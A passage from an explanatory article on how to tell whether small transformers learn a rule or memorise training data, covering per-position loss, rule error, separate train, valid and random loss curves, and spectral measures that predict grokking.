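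The study doesn't show that the models compute parity, because a model could instead store the valid six-bit groups and combine them in new ways. There are only 32 such groups, and each would occur about 128 times at each position in 4,096 examples. Wang and colleagues found that most of the valid groups in the output had occurred in training. A complete list of valid groups would still be a rule for this task, but it wouldn't help with groups of another size.

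### What to log besides average loss

The most useful addition is a separate loss for the positions where the rule fixes the next token, along with the rule error at those positions, because neither is enough alone. Suppose the plus-sign model gives the right even number a probability of 0.20 and each of the other five 0.16. Its rule error would be zero, but its loss would be 1.61, not much below the 1.79 for giving all six equal probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that measures with a threshold can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. Rule error has such a threshold, because an answer counts as right once it is the most probable one.

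It also helps to track the loss on training examples, new examples that follow the rule, and random examples, as Wang and colleagues did. When the transformer learned the rule, the loss on random examples separated from the other two. When it began to memorise, the loss on training examples separated from the loss on new valid ones. Breaking the loss down by position showed that the first separation came from the last bit of each group, the only bit the rule fixes. If a model generates examples, researchers can also count how many exactly copy training examples.

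Researchers should score rare valid inputs separately, because a model could fail on all of them with almost no effect on its overall rule error. In the plus-sign task, for example, the only even number in view may be seven places before the plus sign, with six odd numbers in between. This is true of fewer than one in a thousand plus signs at the end of a window. Researchers should also test throughout training, not just at the end, whether the model is following the rule or a likely shortcut.

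Measurements inside the model may help predict grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracked how evenly variation is spread over directions inside one-layer transformers. In modular arithmetic, the paper used this measure to predict when grokking would occur, an average of 12,370 steps in advance, and the final predictions were off by less than 20% in all ten runs. The measure's critical value was 0.609 for modular arithmetic and 0.655 for rearranging five objects, so researchers would have to find it again for each new task.
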